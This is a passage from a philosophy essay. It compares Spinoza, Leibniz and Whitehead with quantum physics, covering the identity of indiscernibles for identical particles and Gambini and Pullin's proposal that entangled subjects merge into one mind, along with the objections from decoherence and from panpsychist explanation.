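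Schaffer's universe resembles Spinoza's single substance, but Schaffer thinks horses and stones are parts of the universe, whereas Spinoza called them modes. In Jonathan Bennett's reading of Spinoza, extended substance is space itself, and a body is a region of space with certain qualities. When a body moves, these qualities appear in one place after another without anything travelling, as when a thaw moves across the countryside. Physicists think in a similar way when they describe an electron as a vibration in a field.

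The likeness covers only one side of Spinoza's system. A field that fills the universe would be one extended thing, but that wouldn't imply an idea of every vibration. Shimony thought Whitehead made occasions small partly because he feared that very large ones would lead to Spinoza's monism. If so, Whitehead's fear had grown since 1925, when he compared events to the modes of Spinoza's one substance.

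### Leibniz's leaves and identical particles

Leibniz held that two things always differ in some quality of their own, a principle now known as the identity of indiscernibles. He told Clarke about a gentleman who thought he could find two leaves exactly alike and searched a princess's garden for them in vain.

Particles are harder to tell apart than coins. Two tossed coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which give one head and one tail. But physicists have to count only three ways for two photons to share two states of equal energy: both in the first state, both in the second, or one in each. Swapping the photons makes no new arrangement. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose counted photons this way to derive the correct spectrum of the light that hot bodies give out.

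Electrons follow a different rule but are just as alike. Two electrons in a singlet state have the same mass and charge, and each has the same 50/50 chance of being measured as spin up or spin down. The philosopher Simon Saunders found a way to show that there are two of them: each has a spin opposite to the other's but not to its own. This saves a weak form of the principle, but it would not have satisfied Leibniz, who thought relations must rest on differences in the things themselves.

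Leibniz could reply that an electron is only an appearance, and that the monads behind it differ in ways physicists never see. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the hidden differences never affect the counting. A simpler answer is that photons are not separate things, so asking which photon is the first makes no more sense than asking which of two pounds in a bank account is the first. This answer would keep the principle but give up the idea of separate particles, and it fits a field better than a world of separate units.

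Whitehead has the same problem, because he also thought that any two occasions differ in their own character. Shimony considered letting the lines of occasions merge when identical particles share a state. But the conduction electrons in a metal bar share a state throughout the bar, so a single occasion would have to be as long as the bar.

### Do entangled minds become one?

In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, the physicists Gambini and Pullin (2024) address William James's question about how separate feelings could combine into one. They suggest that entangled subjects may lose their separate minds, as entangled particles lose their separate states. They treat states and events as basic and give each an inner, experiential side, rather than giving minds to quarks. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, Gambini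 (2025) adapts Whitehead's term "prehension" and says that a prehension lasts from the event that puts a system into its state until the event that the system produces in something else. On this view, two primitive subjects merge into one when they become entangled.

The same idea is supposed to explain the variety of experience. Describing ten separate spins takes 20 numbers, two for each spin, but describing ten entangled spins can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Gambini and Pullin argue that the additional properties make room for new qualities. Entanglement does provide enough properties, but that doesn't explain why any of them should be a particular quality, such as the smell of coffee.

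The proposal also needs lasting entanglement in the brain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions of the charged atoms in a nerve cell would lose their coherence within 10⁻¹³ seconds, after which their alternatives could no longer interfere. A nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, at least ten billion times as long. Gambini accepts that the view depends on finding something more robust, and cites Matthew Fisher's suggestion that the nuclei in clusters of calcium phosphate could stay entangled. Estimates of how long the nuclei could stay entangled range from under a second to about three weeks, and nobody has shown that a living brain uses them.

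A brain loses coherence because it becomes entangled with its surroundings. So if entanglement alone were enough to form a single mind, the brain would form one with the air around it, and eventually with everything else. Gambini and Pullin need a system that is strongly entangled inside but isolated from its surroundings. That would give a mind a boundary, but a warm, wet brain is unlikely to contain such a system.

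Gambini also thinks that experience influences which nerve cells fire. If the cells fire as often as quantum mechanics predicts, counting firings can't detect this influence, and if they don't, he needs new laws. In either case, entanglement explains at most why there is one subject rather than many. It doesn't explain why there is experience at all, because Gambini and Pullin assumed from the start that quantum states have an experiential side.

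### From quantum states back to experience

If experience is basic, panpsychists also have to explain the physical world in terms of it. In *Missing Entities*, Aleksiev doubts that a popular form of panpsychism can do this, and counts the quantum state among the things it leaves unexplained.

The mathematics of quantum states is hard to connect to experience. The positions of two particles take six numbers to specify, three for each. Their quantum state assigns an amplitude and a phase to every possible set of six. For *N* particles, each set has 3*N* numbers. Nobody knows what it would mean for an experience to have a phase, or how the experiences of separate particles could fix a state that the particles' own states don't fix.

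A panpsychist could attribute experience to the whole state, as a cosmopsychist might, but would then have to explain how separate minds like ours arise from it. Or they could treat the wave as a law, as some pilot-wave theorists do, so that only the particles need an inner nature. That would avoid the difficulty but give up the entangled whole that Gambini and Pullin rely on.

Physicists could narrow these choices by finding a collapse that the Schrödinger equation doesn't predict. This would help process philosophers by supporting real chance and sudden events. It would not show that the events are experiences, because Russellian monists hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that physics describes structure but not what underlies it. A lottery draw also turns many possibilities into one result, and people don't conclude from this that the draw has experiences.
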